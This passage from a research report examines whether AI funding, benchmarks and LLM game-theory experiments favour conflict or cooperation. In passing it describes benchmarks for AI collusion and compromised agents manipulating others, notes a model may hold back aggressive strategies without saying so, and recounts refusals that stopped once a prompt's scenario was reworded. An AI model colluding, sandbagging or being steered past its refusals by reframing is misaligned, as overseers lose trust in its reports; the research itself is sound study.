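Private money has moved quickly towards defence. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study from the London institute Chatham House, gives estimates for 2025. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October, more than double the total for 2024. Total private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion, with large sums going to companies that work on AI and autonomous drones.

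Bego uses a deliberately broad definition of dual-use AI, ranging from the targeting systems of autonomous missiles to commercial cloud services that armies also rent. So we can't tell from an investment in a cloud company whether conflict capabilities are advancing. Investment figures can also count the same money twice. Europe gained at least five specialist defence-technology funds in 2025, bringing its total to 13. When one of these funds buys shares in a start-up, that money can be counted both in the size of the fund and in the amount the start-up raises.

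Most of the available figures for other countries are too broad to compare with the American AI request. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. That total covers all defence spending, though a growing share went to new technology, including AI. Venture capital investment in dual-use AI in the EU grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, but from a low base. Investment in defence technology in the United States is still about three times that of all European NATO members combined.

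Between 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies, an average of less than $11 billion a year. The total is almost the same as the 2027 request for Drone Dominance, but it covers five years and counts signed contracts rather than requested funding.

### Money for cooperation

The visible sums on the cooperation side are far smaller. The multi-agent safety fund that Google DeepMind and its partners announced in June 2026 is worth at most $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants of $500,000 and $347,424 are examples of what a single project costs.

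Adding these three figures could count some money twice, because the foundation is a partner in the fund. The sum would also not be a total for the field, because it would leave out the salaries of companies' own researchers, such as DeepMind's game theory team, and any public money for research on verifying AI agreements. The annual rate depends on how quickly the fund pays out. It would provide at most $5 million a year over two years, or at most $2 million a year over five.

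The $2.2 billion that the US military requested for leading-edge AI research is 220 times the maximum size of the fund. Some of the military money is for ordinary business uses, and research on multi-agent safety can address problems other than cooperation, so this is not a ratio of conflict funding to cooperation funding. But even large errors in classifying the money would not close the gap. If Congress granted only half the request, and only 5% of that strengthened conflict capabilities, that 5% would still be $55 million, more than five times the fund's maximum size.

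An analyst using the same figures could easily underestimate cooperation. If just 1% of that half went to tools for checking ceasefires or communicating in a crisis, that would be $11 million, more than the whole fund. A defence ministry could spend more on cooperation capabilities than the organisations that specialise in them, even while spending much more on conflict. An analyst couldn't tell this from the names of budget lines. The Senate committee's bill contains $5.4 billion for "security cooperation", but this means military help for partners such as Taiwan, the Philippines and Ukraine. Such help may deter an attack, but it isn't research and it doesn't help the opposing sides reach an agreement.

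### What defence agencies ask researchers to do

Funding calls, in which an agency describes the research it wants to fund, contain much more detail than budget tables. Widder and his co-authors downloaded 46,175 of them from the US government's grants website. They kept only the PDF files from the Department of Defense, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. To help choose which documents to read closely, they used a search engine, a statistical model that grouped passages into 40 topics, and a program that matched yearly versions of the same call. They did not try to measure how common each kind of call was.

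Widder and colleagues argue that calls for basic research enlist academics in preparing for war. Basic research is supposedly done without a particular application in mind, which makes it easier for researchers to accept military money with a clear conscience. But a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research and also requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call for research on laser sensing suggests that the results could help direct artillery. Applicants learn to think about military uses because doing so improves their chances of funding.

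*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* shows that the wording of the calls also changed in three programmes that fund university research. In 2017 and 2018, calls described deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, as too fragile to control military systems and said it needed too much data, and several ruled it out. By 2021, one call predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Widder and colleagues call a recurring argument in the calls "one small problem". An agency praises a method, points out one weakness that appears under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. This turns a general method into a military research project without anyone having to describe it as a weapon.

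Some of the calls concern abilities that also matter for cooperation. One in 2011 was for game theory that could handle imperfect information by modelling deception. That could help a commander deceive an enemy or an inspector notice when a state is cheating. A 2019 DARPA call was for simulated agents with the social skills to work in human teams. Understanding teammates is a cooperation capability, but here it would help one side work together against another.

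The study gives good evidence that the label "basic research" doesn't separate civilian science from military aims. It gives much weaker evidence about what the funded researchers did, because a call records what an agency hoped for. A mathematician may add a paragraph on national security to an application without changing the research she had planned. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the grants awarded would add to theirs. Basic research is also a small part of the department's spending on research and development. In 2022, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of that spending, and basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so its share was below 2.5%.

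An analyst would have to trace funding to each project, because funders with different aims can support the same university. Carnegie Mellon University receives 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, but it also houses the laboratory that won the Cooperative AI Foundation's $500,000 grant. Labeling the whole university as strengthening conflict because of its defense funding would misclassify its research on cooperation between machines.

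### Deterrence and civilian benefits

People who favour military research have two main replies to the charge that it simply prepares for war, and one is that it deters attack. CSET argues that defence research gives the United States AI-enabled capabilities that discourage adversaries from attacking and help it fight wars and work with allies. The Department of War makes a similar case, and adds that a favourable military balance with China would give the president leverage to negotiate. If they are right, money spent on weapons can help prevent a war or bring about an agreement.

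This reply affects the expected effect of the research but not the kind of ability it produces. A missile deters an invasion because it can destroy things, so a coder who sorts by capability would still put missile research under conflict. Deterrence also depends on how rivals respond. If they see the spending as a sign of an approaching attack, or match it, both sides spend more and neither is safer. Budgets and funding calls contain no evidence about how rivals will respond.

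The other reply is that civilians benefit. Bego points out that Silicon Valley grew partly on defence contracts and that Cold War military money helped develop semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internet. South Korea, which has stayed ready for war because of its tensions with the North, built up its technology companies in a similar way. Economic research supports the general claim. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) cites Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, who found that defence research produces knowledge that benefits private companies and other countries.

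These examples are strong evidence that military money can produce useful civilian technology. But an invention can make a country richer without making anyone better at reaching agreements. The internet, for example, made both negotiation and fraud easier. Successful cases are also easier to remember than programmes that produced nothing outside the military. And the same money might have achieved as much or more in a civilian programme. Civilian benefits are therefore a reason not to count every military grant as purely harmful, but they don't justify counting those grants as cooperation.

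### How Estonian research changed after 2014

Gao and Ding studied whether a nearby war changed the language of research funding, with a method that can score thousands of projects at once. They used 17,952 Estonian project records from 2000 to 2019, covering every field of science and including national, European and private funding. They compared projects from before and after 2014, when fighting began in the Donbas region of Ukraine. Estonia was not a party to the war, but it borders Russia.

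To find out what war-related research sounds like, they collected 5,449 abstracts about war, crises or technologies with plausible uses in them. They matched these with 5,449 other abstracts from the same fields and years. Without the matching, the method might have learned to recognise engineering instead of war. Next, they turned each text into a list of weights, one for each word or two-word phrase:

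weight = (1 + ln *f*) × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *f* is how often the term appears in the text, *N* is the number of texts, and *n* is how many of them contain the term. Words that are repeated in one text but rare across the others get the most weight. In a set of 10,000 texts, a word that appears three times in one abstract and in only 100 of the texts gets a weight of about 9.7. A word that appears once in the abstract but in half of all texts gets 0.7.

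Gao and Ding averaged the weights of the war-related abstracts and subtracted the average for the matched abstracts. The result is a direction from ordinary vocabulary towards war-related vocabulary. Each project's score shows how far its words lean in that direction.

In an example with only two words, the war-related average is 0.6 for "drone" and 0.2 for "soil", and the other average is 0.2 for "drone" and 0.6 for "soil". Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4 and −0.4, which become 0.71 and −0.71 when scaled to a length of one. A project with weights of 0.8 for "drone" and 0.6 for "soil" scores 0.8 × 0.71 − 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.14. With the two weights swapped, it would score about −0.14.

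Gao and Ding built separate directions for explicit war language, for dual-use technology, and for eight areas such as energy and computer science. They then compared the scores from 2014 onwards with the earlier trend.

| Measure | Change in yearly trend after 2014 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average dual-use score | +0.0003 | 0.046 |
| Median dual-use score | +0.0006 | 0.007 |
| Share of projects with very high dual-use scores | +0.6 percentage points | 0.007 |
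| Average explicit-war score | −0.0003 | 0.07 |

"Very high" means above the level reached by only the top tenth of projects before 2014. The share of such projects began to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster than before, which added up to an extra 3 points by 2019. Explicit war language did not rise in the average project, so a search for words like "war" or "weapon" would have missed the change.

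The finding that only dual-use language rose is less certain when projects are weighted by their funding, so that a €2 million project counts 20 times as much as a €100,000 one, than when they are counted equally. With this weighting, dual-use language from 2014 was 0.0031 above its earlier trend (p = 0.03), with no further change in its growth. Explicit war language was also above its trend, by 0.0021, but the evidence for this is weak (p is between 0.05 and 0.10).

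The study can't establish that the war caused these changes, because it has only 20 yearly observations from one country and other things happened at the same time. For instance, the European Union's research programme Horizon 2020 also began in 2014, and new application rules could have changed how Estonian researchers described their work. Gao and Ding compared the number of recorded events in the war with the dual-use scores a year later, and found that the years ranked in exactly the same order on both measures, but they had only five pairs of years to compare. The number of recorded events jumped from 184 in 2017 to 13,157 in 2018, when they switched to a more detailed database.

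A project with a high dual-use score isn't necessarily military. Research on keeping the electricity grid running in a crisis would use much of the same vocabulary as military research. Computer science had the largest increase of the eight areas, but the study has no separate result for AI, and it leaves out classified defence research.

Gao and Ding did not include a direction for cooperation. An analyst could build one from abstracts on negotiation, arms control and verification, matched with other abstracts from the same fields and years, and score the same projects on both directions. Some projects, such as sensors for watching a border, would score highly on both. The analyst would have to read the full application to find out which use the money was for.

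## Which abilities does the field build benchmarks for?

A benchmark defines what will count as success. Once an ability has a score, researchers can compare methods, publish improvements and show funders that they are making progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks as an implicit competition among developers and argues that popular ones affect where effort and money go. If hacking has fifty good tests and negotiation has two, a student working on hacking can measure progress right away, while one working on negotiation may have to build a test first. Benchmark coverage, the number of tests or test questions for an ability, is therefore evidence about how the field divides its effort among abilities.

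The abilities that a field builds benchmarks for are weak evidence of whether its research strengthens conflict or cooperation, because people also build tests for abilities they want to restrain. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Developers use it to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model or made the model refuse to share it, so they want a low score. A simple count would put WMDP under conflict, although researchers who use it as intended make models less dangerous. Someone who wanted a better weapons adviser could use the same questions to aim for a high score. An observer therefore has to record both which ability a benchmark tests and whether its users are trying to strengthen or weaken that ability.

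### 31 questions on hacking and none on collusion

The largest count of test questions comes from Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*. They compared six popular benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, with the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that matter for large-scale risks. They selected five benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to the companies' public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts.

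Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tests. Prandi and colleagues then compared three language models with the experts and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with them most (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). Gemini labelled all the questions, sometimes giving one question several labels.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
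|---|---|
| Making up information | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

These counts do not show that benchmarks contain hundreds of questions on conflict and none on cooperation. Both of the Code's categories for dealings between AI systems describe failures. It has no category for reaching a fair agreement or checking that others are keeping one, so the study could not have counted any questions on these abilities. The 31 cyber questions are also a poor measure of interest in hacking, because 29 of them come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model can pass an exam on computer security without being able to break into a computer system.

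The agreement figures can't be used to judge the labels in such rare categories. If the 31 labels are right, the experts' sample had only about a 10% chance of including at least one question on offensive cyber ability.

Prandi and colleagues mainly studied general-purpose tests. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks and did not look for specialised tests of hacking or bargaining. The zeros mean that a developer who relied on these six benchmarks would learn nothing about how its model deals with other AI systems, though tests for this may still exist.

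Several benchmarks test negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature that includes LLM-Deliberation, in which several parties, each with its own scoring system, bargain over several issues. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists others, including NegotiationArena and a test of how easily a bargainer falls for hostile tactics. But a negotiation test doesn't necessarily measure cooperation. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* that benchmarks of social ability mostly measure what a model can perceive about others or win for itself. A model that talks its partner into a bad deal could do very well on a test of what it can win for itself.

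### Nine tests of groups of agents

Specialised safety tests are easier to count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 core benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine mainly concern multi-agent safety, the largest group among the catalogue's ten kinds of risk. These nine can be sorted by what they test, using the paper's descriptions.

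| Benchmark | What it tests | Type |
|---|---|---|
| PsySafe | Whether dangerous behaviour spreads from agents that an attacker has given "dark" personality traits | Attack |
| BAD-ACTS | Whether a compromised agent can manipulate others into harmful actions | Attack |
| SafeAgents | How the design of a group affects its resistance to hostile instructions | Attack |
| TAMAS | Resistance to six kinds of attack, including impersonation | Attack |
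| MultiAgentFraudBench | Financial fraud by agents working together | Collusion |
| ColludeBench | Secret collusion in pricing, auctions and peer review | Collusion |
| Colosseum | Collusion within groups that are supposed to share a goal, such as allocating hospital resources | Collusion |
| AgentLeak | Leaks of private information through messages, shared memory and tools | Leakage |
| MAGPIE | Whether agents can work together on a task without revealing secrets | Leakage |

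None of the nine benchmarks mainly tests whether agents can reach a good agreement. MAGPIE comes closest, because its agents have to share some information to complete the task, but the results Li and colleagues report are about leaks and manipulation.

These tests could still help cooperation. Agents that resist corruption make better partners, and an auditor who can detect a price-fixing ring protects its customers. An analyst who sorts the nine by what the agents do would put most of them under conflict, but sorting by what their users want to achieve could put all nine under cooperation.

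The second choice would be too generous, because six of the nine measure only harm. An agent that refused to deal with any other agent would never leak information or join a cartel, so it could get a perfect score on such a test and still be useless as a partner. Researchers who optimised for these scores could make agents both safer and less cooperative. All nine also run in closed test environments with a limited set of tools, and Li and colleagues warn that coverage counts therefore overstate depth.

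The catalogue can't show how rare cooperation tests are, because Li and colleagues included only benchmarks that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment. A test of how well agents divide a budget would not qualify. The catalogue does show that people who build safety tests for groups of agents mostly treat interaction as a source of danger. Multi-agent safety accounts for 9 of the catalogue's 40 benchmarks, or 22.5%, but only 1.9% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Much of that gap may come from the catalogue's restriction to agents, which leaves out large subjects such as interpretability.

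### Tests outside the safety catalogue

A wider inventory, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 210 safety benchmarks but sorted them by how well people already understood the risk, so it does not show how many test cooperation or conflict. It found that 170 of them (81%) tested only known risks defined in advance, and just two could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour. One of these two, LLMArena, puts several agents together and can show herding, in which agents copy one another. No inventory published since May 2026 seems to count tests of cooperation and conflict separately.

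Tests of cooperation are more likely to appear in research on what agents can do. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats coordination among agents as one of a few basic abilities that benchmarks test, alongside tool use, search, and memory and planning. But many benchmarks used for groups of agents don't measure coordination. According to an audit in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), most report only whether the group completed its task. A group can score higher by using more computing power, without its members working together any better.

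The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, measures teamwork more directly. It places a model in a team with a scripted colleague who causes a problem, for example by hiding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork.

How many of its tasks measure cooperation depends on how cooperation is defined. Only the 30 tasks on handling conflict centre on a bargain between parties who want different things, and in those the model is instructed to seek the best combined result. Another 60 tasks, on reporting misconduct and on taking over a weaker model's work, involve noticing or correcting what others have done wrong. If these count as verification, the total rises from 30 to 90. The remaining 150 mostly concern being a good colleague, which can help a team of negotiators or hackers.

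NVIDIA has already added the benchmark to NeMo Gym, its library of training environments, so developers can use the tasks to train models as well as test them. Wu and colleagues kept 80 tasks private to prevent developers from raising their scores by training on the test. Adding a benchmark to a training library can change a portfolio within months of the benchmark's release, but it doesn't show how many developers will use the benchmark.

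### Removing general progress

Larger models usually do better on almost every test, so Ren and colleagues developed a way to measure how closely scores on a safety benchmark follow general improvement.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

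| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm to others in text-based games | −0.50 |
| WMDP, cyber questions | Knows less that is useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS scores correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability test scores did. A developer could raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be misused this way. The WMDP result matters more for the balance between conflict and cooperation, because if more capable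 models generally know more about cyberattacks, research that nobody would label as conflict research can still strengthen conflict capabilities.

Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and found that the correlation with capability could depend on the choice of metric, even within a single benchmark. On R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, the correlation with MMLU scores was 0.71 for one measure of accuracy and 0.16 for another.

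Wang and colleagues also show that results from a small group of models can mislead. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of general capability by scoring a model only on tasks that it can solve alone when it has all the facts. General capability still predicts much of the overall teamwork score, although models of nearly equal capability differ by up to 11 points. The model with the second-lowest overall score did best on the conflict tasks, where the scoring rule rewards holding firm.

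### Comparing negotiation with hacking

An analyst could extend this approach to ask whether negotiation and hacking are still advancing at different rates once general capability is removed. In an invented example, a developer releases a small and a large model in each of two years:

| Model | General capability | Negotiation score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first year | 0 | 40 | 20 |
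| Large, first year | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Small, second year | 2 | 53 | 50 |
| Large, second year | 4 | 63 | 80 |

The average hacking score rises by 30 points, from 35 to 65, which is more than twice the 13-point rise in the average negotiation score, from 45 to 58. But the large model from the first year and the small one from the second have the same general capability, and between them the negotiation score rises by only 3 points and the hacking score doesn't change.

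With more models, the analyst would fit an equation for each ability:

score = starting level + *b* × general capability + *c* × years since the start

Here *b* is 5 for negotiation and 15 for hacking, while *c*, the yearly gain that general capability doesn't explain, is 3 for negotiation and 0 for hacking. To separate *b* from *c*, the analyst needs models of similar capability that came out in different years.

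The reversal that Wang and colleagues found shows that real data would need to cover far more than four models. Each ability would also need more than one test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed, so one hacking test may not represent hacking in general.

The results also depend on which tests make up the capabilities score. None of the 12 that Ren and colleagues used is a coding test. If a developer trained a model on more code and it became better at hacking, its capabilities score might hardly change, and the gain would look specific to hacking. With coding tests added to the score, much of the gain would look like general capability instead. Both versions of the score are defensible, and an analyst should report results for both.

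Neither version would show what caused a gain. The 3 extra points in negotiation could come from research on bargaining, from more conversations in the training data, or from test questions that leaked into that data. The zero for hacking could be the sum of two large, opposite effects, if new attack methods added 5 points and training the model to refuse harmful requests removed 5. An analyst would need experiments to separate these causes, such as training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they use the new bargaining method.

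The adjusted figures help a funder see whether an ability is improving more than general progress explains. They would be a poor guide for someone defending a hospital's computers, who faces the full 30-point increase in hacking ability whatever caused it.

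## Are AI models better at cooperative or aggressive strategy?

Scores on a negotiation test and a hacking test are hard to compare because the tasks and scales differ. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by asking language models to write cooperative and aggressive strategies for the same game, so that both kinds earn points on the same scale.

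### A thousand rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round of the game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but a match lasts 1,000 rounds, so players can punish each other for defecting. The best-known way to do this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat gets 5 points once and 1 in each of the other 999 rounds, an average of 1.004. Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout and average 3.

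Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They asked for whole strategies because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time can fail to detect even that an opponent is copying them. They used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt describes the game in game-theory terms. The "refine" prompt also has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt describes a realistic situation, such as talks on trade protocols, without game theory. For each model and prompt, the researchers collected 25 strategies per attitude, ChatGPT-4o turned them into computer programs, and the resulting 75 programs played each other.

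The researchers used a Moran process, a simple model of evolution, to find out which attitude would spread if people copied whatever worked. Each run starts with 12 players, four of each attitude, who all play each other. The simulation copies one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 have the same attitude. If attitude had no effect on scores, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

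### The Index of Differential Capabilities

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this method to four newer models in May 2026 and introduced the Index of Differential Capabilities (ICD), the ratio of aggressive to cooperative payoffs, to summarise the results. These are the payoffs per round for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Average |
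|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive strategies | 1.000 | 1.893 | 1.861 | 1.585 |
| Cooperative strategies | 1.890 | 2.982 | 2.988 | 2.620 |

The ICD is 1.585 / 2.620, or 0.605, so the aggressive strategies earned about 60% as much as the cooperative ones. This gap has a large effect on the Moran process. If neutral players earn the same as cooperative ones, an aggressive player's average payoffs over its 11 matches initially add up to about 18.0 points, compared with about 28.5 for each of the others. The simulation is then 24% likely to copy an aggressive player but 33% likely to remove one. Aggressive players took over in only 2% of the 500 runs.

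*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) added four Chinese models. The table also includes the two original models, with the payoffs Willis and colleagues reported.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.870 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.599 | 0.830 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454 | 0.825 | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.913 |
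| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.430 | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.614 | 0.807 | 0.771 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.704 | 0.802 | 0.848 |

All 30 ratios are below 1, and they show no general trend towards aggression. The average ratio across the three prompts hardly changed between the two Claude models (0.74 and 0.73). It fell from 0.83 for ChatGPT-4o to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 Mini, although a "mini" model is not a like-for-like successor. The prompt often affects the ratio more than the model generation does.

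Self-critique raised the ratio in all ten models compared with the default prompt. Willis and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the ratio can also rise when aggressive strategies become milder. With self-critique, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 2.645 on average, up from 1.585, mostly because they were less aggressive. The gap between how often its cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. Aggressive strategies took over in 23% of runs with self-critique, but a population made up entirely of them would average 2.43 points a round, compared with 1.00 for those from the default prompt.

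The highest ratio in the table, 0.925, comes mainly from a fall in the cooperative payoff. When Gemini 3.1 Pro criticised its own strategies, the average payoff of the cooperative ones fell from 2.80 to 2.52, while that of the aggressive ones rose only from 2.26 to 2.33. If the cooperative payoff had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen from 0.809 to only 0.834. Anyone who uses the ICD to track progress should therefore report both averages alongside the ratio.

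### How much of the ratio comes from the game?

Two textbook strategies are enough to show how strongly the rules affect the ICD. The aggressive player always defects, and the cooperative and neutral players both use Tit-for-Tat, except in the last row.

| Set-up | Aggressive average | Cooperative average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 rounds, each move with a 10% chance of flipping | 1.50 | 1.90 | 0.79 |
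| 2 rounds | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 rounds, with the others always cooperating | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The ratio in the first row is the same, to three decimal places, as Qwen3-Max's with the default prompt. The aggressive strategies that Qwen3-Max wrote never cooperated, so its very low ratio reflects a crude form of aggression that reciprocating opponents punish for 999 rounds. The same strategies would look highly capable in a two-round match, or against opponents who never retaliate. A ratio below 1 therefore shows that a model's aggressive strategies do worse in a long game against opponents who mostly retaliate, not that the model is generally better at cooperation than at aggression.

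Willis and colleagues also entered the models' strategies in a tournament against 11 standard strategies written by people. The aggressive ones again did poorly, though the researchers point out that these strategies might do better against other opponents.

The index also mixes ability with willingness. In an early version of the prose prompt, two academics could share their findings or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The researchers changed the scenario to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. A model that sometimes refuses may also hold back without saying so, which would lower its aggressive payoff even if it could write a better strategy. The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones, which may also reflect willingness. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either lean towards cooperation when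 left to choose or can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game.

### When aggression takes over

Cooperation does less well in the Moran process when players make mistakes or when most of them start out aggressive. In the noisy runs, each move has a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which aggression took over across models and prompts.

| Starting population | If attitude had no effect | Two original models | Four newer models | Four Chinese models |
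|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal numbers, noise | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, noise | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Noise hurts cooperation because one mistaken defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two players who both meant to cooperate. With the default prompt and equal starting numbers, Qwen3-Max's rate of aggressive takeovers rose from 1% without noise to 44% with it. A developer who tested the model only without noise would greatly underestimate how aggressive its agents might be over an unreliable connection.

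The Chinese models differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from the four American models in the May study. With equal numbers, no noise and the default prompt, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi, 8% for GLM and 9% for DeepSeek. Both groups averaged 5%.

Cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the May study (*Not a Monolith* gives this figure as 9), and in 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. The neutral attitude came first in the rest. The difference between the two studies means little, because neutral and cooperative strategies behave so similarly that tiny changes decide which comes first. The Chinese count rose from 6 to 9 when a different model coded a tenth of the strategies.

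A programming error can make a cooperative plan play aggressively, so it matters which model codes the strategies. In the May study, each company's own model did the coding, so the results could partly reflect programming skill. Zúñiga Bolívar removed this problem in August by having GPT-5.4 Mini code every strategy. *Not a Monolith* says the original study had the same problem, but Willis and colleagues state that ChatGPT-4o coded both models' strategies. A comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore involves a change of coder as well as strategist. Recoding a tenth of the strategies changed the share of aggressive takeovers by at most 4 percentage points, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since the other nine-tenths stayed the same.

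### Worse results in larger groups

In a two-player game, retaliation affects only the opponent, but in a large group, someone who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also punishes everyone else. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied large groups using six models and three games. In one game, each player keeps a unit of money or gives it to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all players. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of their own unit in a group of 4 and about 3% of it in a group of 64. In another game, the group suffers a disaster unless at least half its members contribute. The third involves a shared resource, such as a forest, that collapses if players take too much.

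The researchers told each model to write "collective" or "exploitative" strategies. They then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whichever combination of model and attitude was earning most. The exploitative attitude won in nearly every case. The exception was the shared-resource game with groups of 4, where the collective attitude won all 100 simulations. On a scale from the worst possible collective outcome (0%) to the best (100%), the final populations in the three games reached 20%, 52% and 73% with groups of 4, but only 12%, 20% and 5% with groups of 64.

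Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse collective outcomes when agents put individual gain first. Six models are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of size and reasoning ability, and how closely the models follow instructions could explain part of the result. Mistral 7b, one of the older models, wrote almost the same strategies whether researchers asked for exploitative or collective ones, so its groups suffered less from exploitative users. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to both requests. In the public-fund game, groups made up only of its exploitative strategies got the worst possible result. In the shared-resource game, its collective strategies were the only ones to reach the best possible result at every group size. A better model can therefore be better at both cooperative and aggressive strategy, and the outcome depends on what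 its users ask for.

In the disaster game, GPT-5 Mini sometimes failed without trying to exploit anyone. It invented a rota for contributing, although the players could not communicate and the instructions ruled out such schedules. Its strategies then punished the other players for not following a rota they knew nothing about.

These results seem to conflict with the May study, in which cooperation held up among newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the size of the population or the way successful strategies spread could explain the difference. Size could plausibly matter because it is hard to punish one member of a large group. A later version of the large-group experiment used newer small models and several words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "self-interested". In groups of 64, collective strategies still made up only 9–20% of the final population.

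### Welfare Diplomacy

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives players only two moves, and in these experiments they could not talk to each other. Welfare Diplomacy, the 2023 variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players earn points for supply centres they hold without keeping armies, is much closer to politics. Mukobi and colleagues designed it so that skilled play would favour cooperation among all the players, and so that the best outcomes for everyone would require little betrayal or plotting by some players against the rest.

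They proved that such outcomes exist in a simplified version with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre and then disarms in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others jointly seize that player's centres. For almost any choice of year, no single player gains by breaking the agreement. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points but requires more skill, because the players must then be able to rearm and coordinate a punishment.

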